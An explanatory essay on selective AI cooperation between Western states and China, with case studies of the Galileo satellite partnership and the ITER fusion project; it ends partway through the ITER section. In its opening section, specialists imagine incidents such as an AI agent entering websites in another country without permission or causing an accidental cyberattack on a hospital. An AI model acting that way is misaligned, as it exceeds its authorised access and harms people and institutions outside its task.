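# Selective cooperation between Western states and China on AI, and how trust can be rebuilt

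## What is selective cooperation, and why would rivals want it?

Selective cooperation means states work together on a few chosen subjects while competing or withholding things from each other on the rest. Western states and China are trying it with artificial intelligence (AI). American and Chinese companies make the world's most powerful AI models, though observers generally put the Chinese models slightly behind. Both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength.

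Each government also restricts what the other can get. The American rules mostly cover the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again to limit remote access, which lets customers use such chips without owning them. China uses minerals as leverage. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and later suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

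Yet in September 2026 the same two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked specialists what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) getting into websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports both President Xi Jinping's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and his ministries' objections to the chip rules that the Commerce Department had issued three days before.

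A government can want its rival to have fewer chips and also want a phone call when one of the rival's systems goes wrong, without contradicting itself. In practice the two aims conflict, because a useful warning reveals something about the system that failed. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### The main terms

Scholars of international relations disagree on what "cooperation" and its near-synonyms mean. The definitions here come from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which is also the fullest treatment of that question.

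Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue them separately. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, for example, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses, but the statement set up no joint work. Collaboration means working together towards a shared goal, as when the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models, ran a joint safety-testing exercise.

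Cooperation includes both coordination and collaboration, and the United States and China have done both. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is coordination. American and Chinese scientists have also written AI papers together for years, which is collaboration. The difference matters for trust because coordination doesn't require either side to hand anything over, whereas collaboration usually requires them to share staff, data or equipment. Suspicious governments can be expected to start with coordination, as these two have on AI.

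Technology transfer is the movement of know-how, designs, equipment or skills from one party to another, either by contract, as with a licensed factory, or without consent, as with a stolen blueprint. It can go in both directions. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and the lab's first head later founded a Chinese AI company. In 2015, a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced AI research well beyond China.

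A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. AI models that find software flaws are one example, because a hospital's engineers can use them to repair the flaws and an attacker can use them to break in. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when the American company Anthropic unveiled its model Mythos in 2026, people in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon.

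Technical AI safety is research in computing, engineering or mathematics that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. The term doesn't cover legal research, such as comparing two countries' AI laws. A technical standard is a published specification for how to build, measure or test something, so that different makers' products work together or different laboratories' results can be compared.

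Diplomats distinguish Track I talks, which are between governments, from Track II talks, in which scholars or former officials meet without government authority. The American and Chinese governments held a Track I meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track II has been more active. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes years of quiet meetings on loss of control over AI systems, on cyber and biological threats, and on what each side means by its terms. Participants can't commit their governments to anything, which limits what the meetings can achieve but is probably also part of why they have survived.

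### Four reasons to cooperate with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons from game theory why rivals might cooperate on a strategic technology. They do not claim the list is complete.

The most familiar reason for rivals to cooperate is that no state can manage some risks alone. Criminals who launder money through cryptocurrency work across borders, so the American and Chinese governments have agreed to act against them together. Other risks require restraint from both sides. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons addresses one of these, since both countries remain in danger if only one keeps AI out of its nuclear command. Xiao makes the Chinese case for AI safety mainly on this ground, and also worries that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, biological capabilities that only state laboratories used to have. That last risk looks like the easiest to cooperate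 on, since neither government would be the culprit.

This reason only has force if both governments believe in the risk, which they did not at their 2024 talks in Geneva. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the rules requiring a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. By May 2026, the newspaper reports, alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted officials to explore new talks. Officials were now considering an argument that had failed two years earlier, and the main change since then was in what the models could do.

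A second reason applies to the side that is ahead. It may give its rival some technology and ask for nothing in return, because the leading side is safer if the rival has it. The standard example is the permissive action link, a device that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, during an arms race and around the time of its worst crises.

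According to Bucknall and colleagues, two conditions made this possible. First, both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, since a warhead that a rogue officer or a confused crew fired at an American city would have been just as destructive as one that Moscow had ordered. Second, the early devices were little more than locks on the firing controls, simple enough for the Americans to explain without compromising sensitive information about their weapons. The locks also added nothing to a warhead's range or yield, so sharing the technology made Soviet weapons safer for everyone without making them more dangerous in a deliberate war.

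The second condition does not last for ever. Later permissive action links encrypt the firing parameters themselves, and some can wreck the warhead if someone tampers with it. An engineer explaining such a device would also have to explain a good deal about the weapon. The early 1960s were a favourable time for cooperation because the safety device was still separate from the weapon.

Bucknall and colleagues apply the same conditions to AI. If a country found a technique that reliably made AI systems less likely to copy and improve themselves without human approval, they argue, it could share the technique as long as doing so reduced the risk worldwide and revealed nothing sensitive about its companies or security. It is unclear whether many AI safety techniques resemble the early lock more than the later, encrypted one. A procedure for reporting incidents is plausibly like the early lock,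 while a training method that shapes everything a model does is much closer to the encrypted one.

The third reason is to lower the danger that one side misreads the other. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, describes an early attempt. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly overhead, so that each could see that the other was not preparing for war. The Soviet government rejected the proposal two weeks later. The Open Skies Treaty later took up the idea with much more care for the country being observed. The aircraft fly unarmed and carry standard sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the plane first or insist on supplying its own. The sensor standard serves a diplomatic purpose, because both air forces know in advance exactly how much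 the cameras can see.

Measures of this kind are called confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that make it harder to mistake the other side's intentions. The best-known is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963 and which the two governments used during the Six-Day War. Xiao writes that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a technical failure from unintended escalation or a deliberate strike. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave nearly the same reason when he said that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Of the four reasons, this one requires the least trust, because a government can prefer asking its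 rival to guessing even if it dislikes the rival or doubts the rival's account of its long-term aims.

The fourth reason is that some projects are too expensive or too difficult for one country, so rivals pool their money and skills. The American and Russian space agencies did this on the International Space Station, and China, the United States, Russia and the European Union do it in ITER, the experimental fusion reactor. This is probably the weakest of the four reasons for the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety. In the data that Bucknall and colleagues examine, American researchers working without foreign co-authors produce a large majority of American papers, which gives little sign that the field needs Chinese money. A smaller Western country with few AI laboratories of its own might find this reason more persuasive.

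Academics and companies often work with people in a rival country for their own reasons, which have nothing to do with geopolitics. A colleague there may have the right expertise, or a product may have to work with other products in a large market. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, while cooperation between the two governments on AI has remained limited. Any policy of selective cooperation therefore starts from a lot of existing contact, most of which governments did not plan.

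### Does any cooperation help the side that is behind?

The main objection in the United States is that the leading country has more to lose, because China would learn more than America from any joint work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

A joint project that is only about safety could still help a rival in other areas in two ways. First, its results may also improve AI capabilities. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This can make the model less likely to produce harmful text, but it also makes the model more useful. Researchers call such a side effect a capability externality. Second, the project may give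 the weaker partner knowledge or resources that it can use for other purposes.

Chinese officials have the opposite worry, that limits on AI development agreed today would keep the United States ahead. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Xiao complains in milder terms that American policymakers view AI governance in terms of containment. Both the American and Chinese fears can be reasonable, because sharing knowledge could help China close the gap, while accepting limits could keep the gap in place.

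Bucknall and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the subject. They assess areas of AI safety research against four risks and conclude that verification (checking whether a claim about an AI system is true) and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. By contrast, tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon involve information that governments keep secret for good reason.

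The permissive action link is a counterexample to the claim that any cooperation helps the weaker side at the leader's expense. It lowered the Soviet Union's chance of firing a weapon by mistake, and the United States gained from that too. That claim treats making a rival safer as the same as making it stronger, but on some subjects cooperation can make a rival safer without making it stronger.

On other subjects they don't, and someone has to judge in advance which subjects those are. That judgement can go out of date. Bucknall and colleagues note that nuclear research and early AI research both looked harmless enough to share before their importance for national security became clear. The paper also examines risks rather than benefits, and its authors all give Western affiliations, so a Chinese team might well draw up a different list of what is safe to share.

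Past dealings affect these judgements, especially technology-transfer failures, in which one party believes that know-how moved, or failed to move, in breach of the bargain. American officials tend to complain of theft. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones, a charge that China called "groundless". China more often complains of being shut out, mainly through export controls. Europe's partnership with China on the Galileo navigation satellites had broken down long before either dispute.

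## Why did Europe's satellite partnership with China break down?

Galileo is the European Union's satellite-navigation system, equivalent to the American Global Positioning System (GPS). It was planned to have 30 satellites orbiting at about 23,000 kilometres, each carrying atomic clocks and broadcasting the time. A receiver uses the time stamp on a signal to work out how long the signal took to arrive, then multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs signals from four satellites because it has to work out its three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. A country needs very good clocks to build a useful system, because light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is wrong by ten billionths of a second puts the measured distance out by three metres.

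China joined the project in 2003 but had lost its place in the management by the end of 2006. Soon afterwards, China and Europe were arguing about which side's military could jam the other's satellites.

### Why Europe wanted its own satellites and a Chinese partner

The US Department of Defense owns and runs GPS and can degrade its signal. Günter Hein, who worked on Galileo for more than two decades, writes in his history *Inside Galileo* (2026) that the American military limited civilian accuracy to roughly 100 metres during the 1991 Gulf War. It lifted the restriction in May 2000 but could have reimposed it. Matias writes in *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (2007) that European forces depended entirely on GPS in the Kosovo war, which worried the governments that wanted Europe to be able to act without the United States.

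Hein thinks Europe had sound motives to end the GPS monopoly and to enter a technology that much of the digital economy would come to depend on. He is skeptical of the other official arguments for Galileo. He thinks that politicians needed a story to justify spending billions, and that some of the economic forecasts turned out to be weak when examined.

To set Galileo apart from GPS, European governments promised a civil system under civil control. Yet one of Galileo's five services, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), was an encrypted signal for government users such as police and border guards. Official documents did not list the armed forces among its users, but according to Hein, the working understanding was that the military "may use it", and engineers developed the PRS to close to a military specification.

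Partners from outside Europe would share the cost of Galileo, make it harder for Washington to sideline, and supply customers for European receivers and services. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009) lists similar aims for all of Galileo's foreign agreements, including access to new markets and the promotion of Galileo as an international standard. China was the most valuable potential partner. Loyola de Palacio, the European Commission vice-president responsible for the programme, expected Chinese participation to help make Galileo the world's main infrastructure for location services. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009), President Chirac of France also saw Chinese membership as a way to promote a "multipolar" world with less American influence.

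China already had its own system, Beidou, but its three satellites covered only the region around China and were much less accurate than Galileo was meant to be. Matias thinks Beijing saw Galileo as a chance to weaken American dominance of satellite navigation and to gain expertise.

### What each side was supposed to get

Europe and China signed their agreement on 30 October 2003. Matias puts the Chinese pledge at €230 million or more, while the trade newspaper SpaceNews and Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* both give about €200 million. The agreement doesn't specify the amount, which the negotiators left to a separate deal.

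SpaceNews reported in June 2006 that China would spend almost all of the money at home, on ground installations and on building a domestic industry for navigation products. The European auditors broadly confirm this. China paid €5 million, about a fortieth of the sum in the headlines, into the capital of the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the development phase from Brussels. The rest of its contribution was to pay Chinese companies for work under contracts with the European Space Agency (ESA), but the auditors found that China and Israel, which had a similar deal, did not provide these industrial contributions in full.

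In return, Chinese companies were to supply the first four Galileo test satellites with the search-and-rescue equipment that picks up distress beacons from ships and aircraft. The partners also opened a training centre in Beijing, and several Chinese nationals worked at the Joint Undertaking's offices in Brussels.

The rights that came with the money were much vaguer. *China set to join the Galileo programme*, a notice from the EU's research news service CORDIS, promised China a "stakeholding" in the Joint Undertaking. A release on the news site Scoop (2003) announced that China would take an active part in building the system. In the treaty itself, the Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System* (2003), the parties agreed only to a partnership "in accordance with the procedures and rules governing the management of GALILEO" and said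 they "welcome" a Chinese entity into the Joint Undertaking. The treaty does not specify how many votes China would have, or what would happen to its stake when the Joint Undertaking closed.

Under the 2003 agreement, the two sides would have to negotiate a separate agreement to extend cooperation to the PRS, the system's security features or classified information. China therefore had no right to the encrypted PRS signal in 2003, although it could ask for access, and by 2006 it was asking. It is hard to argue that Europe took the PRS away from China, because Europe had not granted China access to it.

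### How the partnership came apart

The United States had opposed Galileo before China was involved. In 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO governments that Galileo could interfere with military operations that relied on GPS. After Europe's agreement with China, Washington also objected that Europe would be helping to modernise China's army and undermining its own arms embargo, in place since the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. European officials replied that the Chinese army would have no access to the PRS. Matias describes these objections in some detail but doesn't connect them to a particular European decision against China. American pressure probably made European governments more cautious, but it is hard to establish by how much. Its clearest effect was on the choice of radio frequencies, where the EU gave way to Washington in June 2004.

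An administrative change ended China's membership. The Joint Undertaking was a temporary body for the development phase. In July 2004 the EU set up a Supervisory Authority to look after the public interest in Galileo, and that October China's National Remote Sensing Centre joined the Joint Undertaking. When the Joint Undertaking closed at the end of 2006, the Supervisory Authority took over its work. The Authority had no place for governments from outside Europe, partly because it would also manage the PRS.

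Europe doesn't seem to have planned China's exclusion from the start, because the auditors note that nobody had planned the transfer when the Authority was created. Israel, which had also paid into the Joint Undertaking, lost its place in the same way, and the auditors record damaged relations with both countries. Fear of China mattered, but it alone would have given Europe little reason to drop Israel too. After a meeting of transport ministers on 9 June 2006, one European official told SpaceNews that there was agreement at least that the Chinese could not join the Supervisory Authority.

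In the same weeks, Chinese officials told their European counterparts that they would expand Beidou into a global system, then known in English as Compass. Rainer Grohe, who ran the Joint Undertaking, raised his concerns with Beijing. Chinese officials replied that Compass was military and Galileo commercial, so Compass would not affect China's role in Galileo. Li Yuanzheng, a member of the National People's Congress, argued that China's demand for navigation was large enough for both. That November the state news agency, Xinhua, announced that the new Beidou would also offer an open civilian service from 2008, accurate to ten metres and possibly free of charge. This service would compete directly with Galileo, from which Europe still hoped to make money.

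By then those hopes were fading. Private investors were supposed to pay for at least two-thirds of Galileo's deployment and run the system under a concession, but the negotiations stalled in early 2007, and the EU decided that year to fund everything from its own budget. According to the auditors, the Commission expected in 2000 that the system would cost €3.3 billion, of which the public would pay €1.8 billion. Their figure for 2007 was €5.6 billion, all of it public. A Chinese contribution of €200 million would have been 6 per cent of the 2000 estimate but less than 4 per cent of the 2007 one.

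Procurement also changed. ESA would now buy the satellites, launches and ground systems on the EU's behalf, in six packages. Under the old arrangement, Chinese money had gone to Chinese firms for Galileo work, which did not obviously fit a programme that European taxpayers funded in full and European security services intended to use.

### What China learned from Europe

In the best-documented transfer, Temex Neuchâtel Time, a Swiss company that was building the clocks for Galileo, contracted to sell China 18 to 20 rubidium atomic clocks for its new satellites. Its chief executive, Pascal Rochet, described the deal to SpaceNews in June 2006. The Swiss authorities had to approve the export, but the technology was under no embargo. The clocks resembled a model Temex had designed in the mid-1990s for a Russian science satellite and were about three times less accurate than Galileo's own rubidium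 clocks.

Galileo satellites also carry hydrogen masers, which keep better time than rubidium clocks. ESA had paid to develop them, and Temex could not export them without ESA's permission. In *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, Dinerman wrote that China was buying masers and called the sale proof that international export rules were too weak. Rochet, who was the seller, gave an account that contradicts Dinerman's.

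The Chinese order of twenty clocks would have equipped five satellites at Galileo's rate of four per satellite. Rochet inferred from what he knew of the order that the customer was planning 21 satellites. *Compass Chinese satnav or Galileo bluff* (2006) argued instead that so small an order could not support a global system, and that China might be bluffing to get a bigger role in Galileo. Later launches showed that China was not bluffing, though the order fits a first batch of satellites better than a whole constellation.

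Chinese engineers will also have learned from the work. A team that builds equipment for a European satellite has to know how that equipment connects to the rest, and people who work in a programme's head office learn how its managers plan and test. The agreement provided for this transfer of knowledge, listing satellite manufacturing, launch services and ground stations as subjects for industrial cooperation.

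The more serious allegations are much less specific. Dinerman believed that China had joined mainly to learn how to build a modern navigation system. Matias thought it would be almost impossible to stop technology from reaching China. *Galileo and the Chinese*, an early 2009 commentary in The Space Review, raised the question of how Chinese engineers had matched the accuracy of GPS so quickly. All three are suspicions about motive or opportunity, and none identifies a design that China took without permission. This doesn't rule out theft, but the documented transfers are a licensed sale of second-best clocks and some contract work.

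### Why the two sides fought over frequencies

A navigation signal travels more than 20,000 kilometres to the ground and is very faint when it arrives. Several systems can still share a band of frequencies, because each satellite transmits its own code and a receiver searches for specific codes. The other signals add only a little background noise. A jammer fills the band with noise so much stronger than the satellites' signals that nearby receivers cannot pick out any code.

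In a war, each army wants to jam the enemy's satellite navigation in the combat zone without losing its own. It can do so if the two encrypted signals are on separate frequencies, but if they overlap, jamming one also jams the other. A 2008 SpaceNews editorial gave a peacetime example in which security officials want to block Beidou around a threatened dam or nuclear plant. If the signals overlapped, the officials would also cut off their own emergency teams from the PRS, Galileo's encrypted service.

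Europe had once tried to put the United States in this position. France wanted the PRS on the same frequencies as the new GPS military signal, so that American forces could not jam Galileo without also jamming their own signal. Washington refused to cooperate on those terms, and under the agreement of June 2004 the EU moved the PRS to other frequencies. In effect, Europe accepted that the American military could jam Galileo while still using GPS. Two years later China announced that it would place its own encrypted signal over the PRS, and perhaps over the American one as well.

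International law gave Europe little help. Governments file the frequencies they plan to use with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and must then put a satellite into orbit before a deadline to keep their claim. Europe launched its first test satellite in December 2005 and China followed in April 2007, so both kept their claims. Launching first would have helped Europe if the Chinese signal had disrupted Galileo in ordinary use. SpaceNews reported in March 2009 that the two signals could operate safely side by side and that the dispute therefore did not involve the ITU, although a Commission spokesman warned of interference that could make both systems unusable. The overlap would become a problem only if somebody started jamming signals in a war, and the ITU does not settle wartime disputes.

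First use also brought a practical advantage. The side with more satellites in orbit can wait for the other to adjust, because changing plans is cheaper while satellites are still being designed. In March 2009 China was planning ten launches of navigation satellites within 20 months, while Europe planned to have four satellites in orbit by 2011 and to begin launching the other 26 around 2014. ESA's project manager said Europe would buy its satellites in three batches, which left time to modify the PRS if Beidou's presence in orbit made that necessary. Moving the PRS would still have been awkward, because it would probably have reopened the agreement with Washington.

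Chinese officials were in no hurry to reach a deal. Yin Jun of the science ministry told a conference in Munich that two years of talks had brought "no concrete progress", partly because the engineers were too busy building Beidou to negotiate. Shen Dingli of Fudan University in Shanghai said that Europe would have to offer compensation, and that China would not trade the frequency at all if it had unique military advantages. The United States had made its own deal with Europe more attractive by offering technical help for Galileo, but Europe had nothing obvious to offer China that was worth as much as the frequency.

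The talks did not change China's position. A few years later Inside GNSS reported that negotiators had made little progress, and an ESA official responsible for relations with China told a meeting in Brussels that "no one talks about it any more". Both sides kept launching satellites. *China's Military-Civil Fusion in Space* (Diallo, 2025) describes Beidou as a global system that guides Chinese farm machinery and missiles, with an upgraded generation of satellites due from 2027. Europe added two more satellites to Galileo in December 2025.

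### Did China take the know-how, or did Europe withhold the partnership?

Dinerman argues that China wanted launch contracts and technical insight, and had no reason to stay once full membership was out of reach. The timing gives this some support. China declared an independent navigation system a priority in a 2000 government white paper, three years before it signed with Europe. It also ordered Swiss clocks while it was still a shareholder in the Joint Undertaking. But the European negotiators knew about Beidou, the Chinese system, so China can hardly have deceived them about it. They praised it in the opening lines of the agreement and promised to help find frequencies for it.

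In the Chinese account, Europe offered a partnership and then withdrew it. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," Gongling Sun, the European representative of a Chinese state satellite company, told the Brussels meeting. Shen complained that China had not received equal treatment. Much of this is accurate. European officials advertised a stake in the programme, and three years later the stake expired with nothing to replace it. The Space Review goes further, writing that the Chinese "paid the EU for the privilege" of being shut out. That is an exaggeration, since they paid €5 million and officials expected to refund most of it.

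The evidence supports the Chinese complaint about governance better than the Western complaint about know-how. China lost its seat through a reorganisation in which it had no say, whereas the technology known to have reached it came with a Swiss licence or an ESA contract. The two accounts can both be true, since a government can join a project to learn from it and still resent being thrown out. Dinerman himself told The Christian Science Monitor in 2009 that the Chinese had felt "insulted and disrespected". Hein, writing from the European side, mentions only that China's involvement diminished as Beidou matured, and omits the exclusion that the Chinese remember.

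Some observers saw the frequency plan as revenge. Eric Hagt of the World Security Institute in Washington raised the possibility that it was "payback for being booted out of Galileo". Others suspected a bid for access to the PRS. China announced the plan in the spring of 2006, when its exclusion was likely but not yet formal, so either motive is possible. A simpler military explanation, which doesn't depend on revenge, is that the overlap protects Beidou from European jamming.

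Resentment over the satellite project also affected other research. Hartwig Bischoff, a Commission official, admitted at the Brussels meeting that Chinese participation in EU research had fallen in all areas after the quarrel, though he believed it was recovering.

### Would Beidou exist without Galileo?

China would almost certainly have built its own satellite navigation system even if it had been given a seat on a European board. Chinese officials described Galileo as a business matter and their own system as a strategic interest. The EU had refused to depend on GPS even though the United States was an ally, and China, as a rival power, had even more reason not to depend on Europe.

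Without the Swiss clocks, Beidou might well have arrived later. Rochet estimated in 2006 that about 80 Chinese scientists had been working on atomic clocks for five or six years and would probably match Temex's rubidium clocks in another three or four. If he was right, the Swiss sale saved China a few years at most, and only for its first satellites. China could probably have met its ITU deadline without the Swiss clocks, since a satellite with a mediocre clock can still transmit. The sale went through under Swiss export law, so China might have been able to buy the clocks without joining Galileo.

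Europe may have sped up Beidou more by excluding China than by teaching it. Hagt thought the treatment China received "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead". Shen said Europe had forced China to understand that it did not much need Galileo. Neither man witnessed the Chinese leaders' decision on the schedule, but their view fits the pace of launches after 2007. Without the quarrel, China might also have been more willing to negotiate over frequencies, though the military case for the overlap would have been the same.

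### What the agreement left open

The partnership broke down partly because the agreement was vaguely drafted. The negotiators used words such as "partnership" without defining the rights that came with them. A Chinese official could reasonably take a "stakeholding" to mean a say in running Galileo, while a European official could take it to mean a share of the work until the development phase ended. This ambiguity let both sides sign without having to discuss what would happen in 2007.

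The agreement with China also defines Galileo as a civil system, with open, commercial and safety-of-life services. The Public Regulated Service (PRS), which has military uses, appears only later, as a matter for separate discussion. By contrast, the EU's satellite-navigation agreement with the United States, published on EUR-Lex, describes GPS from the start as a dual-use system. If the agreement with China had described Galileo the same way, the two sides would have had to decide at the outset which bodies China could join. The PRS came from the same satellites as the civil signals, under the same management, whereas the early locks on nuclear weapons were separate devices. Europe therefore could not easily involve China in the civil signals while keeping it away from the PRS.

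Either party could end the agreement with three months' notice, and arrangements already under way would continue. The agreement has no rules for refunding deposits, buying out a shareholder or dealing with unfinished equipment. In June 2006 officials could say only that the €5 million would "likely" be returned, minus expenses. The parties also promised to exchange information about their frequency filings, but they did not promise to keep their encrypted signals apart. They agreed to settle any dispute by "friendly consultations".

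Even these clauses may never have had legal force. The agreement was to take effect once the parties had notified each other that their internal procedures were complete. The UK government's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System* (2007) reprinted the text nearly four years after the signing, with the note "not in force". In *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System*, the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank lists ratifications by Germany, Britain and a dozen other states, the last in 2012, but none by China, France or the EU itself.

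Governments planning joint work on AI safety would face similar gaps. They would need to write down who may see a model's inner workings, whether security agencies may use the results, and who keeps the test data and software if one side withdraws.

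## Why has fusion research with China lasted longer?

On 21 November 2006, China signed a treaty with the EU and five other partners to build ITER, a fusion reactor in southern France. Weeks later, China lost its place in Galileo's management. It is still a member of ITER, which remains under construction.

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. ITER will fuse two forms of hydrogen at well over 100 million degrees Celsius. No solid wall can hold fuel that hot, so magnets will keep it suspended inside a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. ITER is an experiment and will not supply electricity. Nobody has yet fully mastered the controlled, sustained reaction that a power station would need, according to *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Evroux, 2026).

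### Who pays, who votes and who owns the results

ITER's seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the nuclear-energy community to which all EU states belong. Euratom pays about five elevenths of the construction cost and each of the others about one eleventh. The treaty, *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), gives every member a seat on the governing council and a vote weighted by its contribution. Decisions on the total budget, the cost shares, the director-general and the admission of new members must be unanimous, so China can block any of them, a guarantee it did not have in Galileo.

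Members contribute mostly components, along with staff and some cash. Each has a "domestic agency" that orders its share of the parts, usually from its own industry, and delivers them to France. Every member therefore gets practice building fusion equipment.

ITER's rules on knowledge distinguish what members invent during the project from what they already had. If a Chinese institute devises a better way to weld a magnet case while working for ITER, it may patent the method, but the other members get a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. If a European company wants the method for a commercial fusion plant, the institute must offer it terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. The treaty encourages licensing for uses outside fusion but does not require it.

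Older trade secrets have more protection. A supplier whose part depends on one must let the ITER Organization, which runs the project, use the secret in confidence to build, operate and repair the reactor. Other members have no free access to it and can expect only "best efforts" to offer them a paid licence or sell them the finished part. A European manufacturer can therefore supply a component for the shared reactor without teaching a Chinese competitor how to make it. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a database in which contractors declare what they brought to the project and what they invented during it. Specialists from all the members have met every year since 2009 to discuss the details.

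Members may use what they receive through ITER only for peaceful purposes. The treaty doesn't require them to break national export-control laws, so a government can still withhold a sensitive item. The members knew when they signed that this left a good deal to each government's discretion.

The ITER treaty runs for 35 years. No member could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten, and Euratom, as host, cannot withdraw. A member that left now would still owe its contribution to construction, and the licences it had granted would remain valid.

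### A European magnet made in China

The history of one magnet shows how these rules work in practice. ITER needs six large ring-shaped magnets to shape the plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens. The ITER Organization designed them, and Russia agreed to supply one and Europe the other five. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, decided to make four of its five on the reactor site.

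PF6, the smallest of Europe's five coils, was the only one that could travel by sea and road. It is about 10 metres across and weighs 400 tonnes. According to ITER's *A celebration for the first ring coil*, Fusion for Energy sought an industrial partner for PF6 in 2013 and chose the Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They signed an agreement that October. ITER China, the Chinese domestic agency, describes PF6 as the only such package of work that the EU outsourced overseas.

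The institute built a special workshop beside a waterway and assigned about 70 people to the work. They wound superconducting cable into flat double spirals, accurate to within 1.5 millimetres, then stacked nine of these and bonded them together with insulation. After high-voltage tests in Hefei, the team finished the magnet in September 2019, roughly nine months after the original delivery date. World Nuclear News' *Assembly of ITER magnet system starts* reports that it reached Fusion for Energy in July 2020. The Europeans then tested it at low temperature in their own factory. In April 2021 a Chinese-French consortium lowered it into the reactor pit in about eight and a half hours, with engineers from Hefei on site.

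Knowledge moved in both directions. The design and specifications came from France, and the Hefei engineers had the skill to build a working magnet from them. Fusion for Energy said it had chosen a Chinese partner for its "resources and expertise", so Europe was already buying Chinese competence by 2013, whereas China had been the customer for the Galileo clocks. The Hefei institute also gained, since Europe paid it to spend six years building a very large magnet to someone else's exacting standards. Its director, Song Yuntao, said the work had built "mutual trust" (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2020).

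It is harder to tell how much of this experience China used in its own machines. In October 2025 Shanghai Electric delivered a 400-tonne steel magnet case to a research centre in Hefei. It is about twice as heavy as ITER's equivalents, according to World Nuclear News' *World's largest toroidal field coil box delivered*. But the case is for a different kind of magnet from PF6, and its makers spent five years working on separate problems, so it is weak evidence that they used lessons from PF6.

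### What the laboratories gained from each other

European and Chinese fusion scientists were working together long before ITER. Alain Bécoulet, a French physicist who is now ITER's chief scientist, has worked with Chinese colleagues since 1991 and helped set up a French-Chinese fusion centre, SIFFER. He recalled in an interview for Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026) that China started with extremely small laboratories and very little know-how. He attributed its rise to heavy investment, training and international cooperation.

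ITER now gets help from China in return. Xinhua reports in the Korean version of the interview that ITER's scientists use two Chinese tokamaks, EAST in Hefei and HL-3 in Chengdu, to predict experimental results and test components. EAST has kept its plasma above 100 million degrees for more than 1,000 seconds. Such long runs are useful to ITER because a power station would have to run for far longer than most experiments do.

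A third Chinese machine, BEST, is under construction in Hefei and is technically similar to a small ITER. Bécoulet said ITER and the Chinese Academy of Sciences will commission BEST together, so that ITER's staff can try out procedures and tools before they need them in France. If this goes ahead, the Europeans will learn from a Chinese reactor that is ahead of their own.

Bécoulet has received a Chinese state prize for scientific cooperation and was speaking to a Chinese state agency, so his praise deserves some caution. The plan for BEST is better evidence, since ITER would have little reason to spend its engineers' time on a machine they couldn't learn from.

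### Did Europe train a competitor?

ITER's builders were supposed to finish in 2016 but now expect full operation only in 2039. The US Congressional Research Service estimates that the cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars. These figures come from Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Economist.

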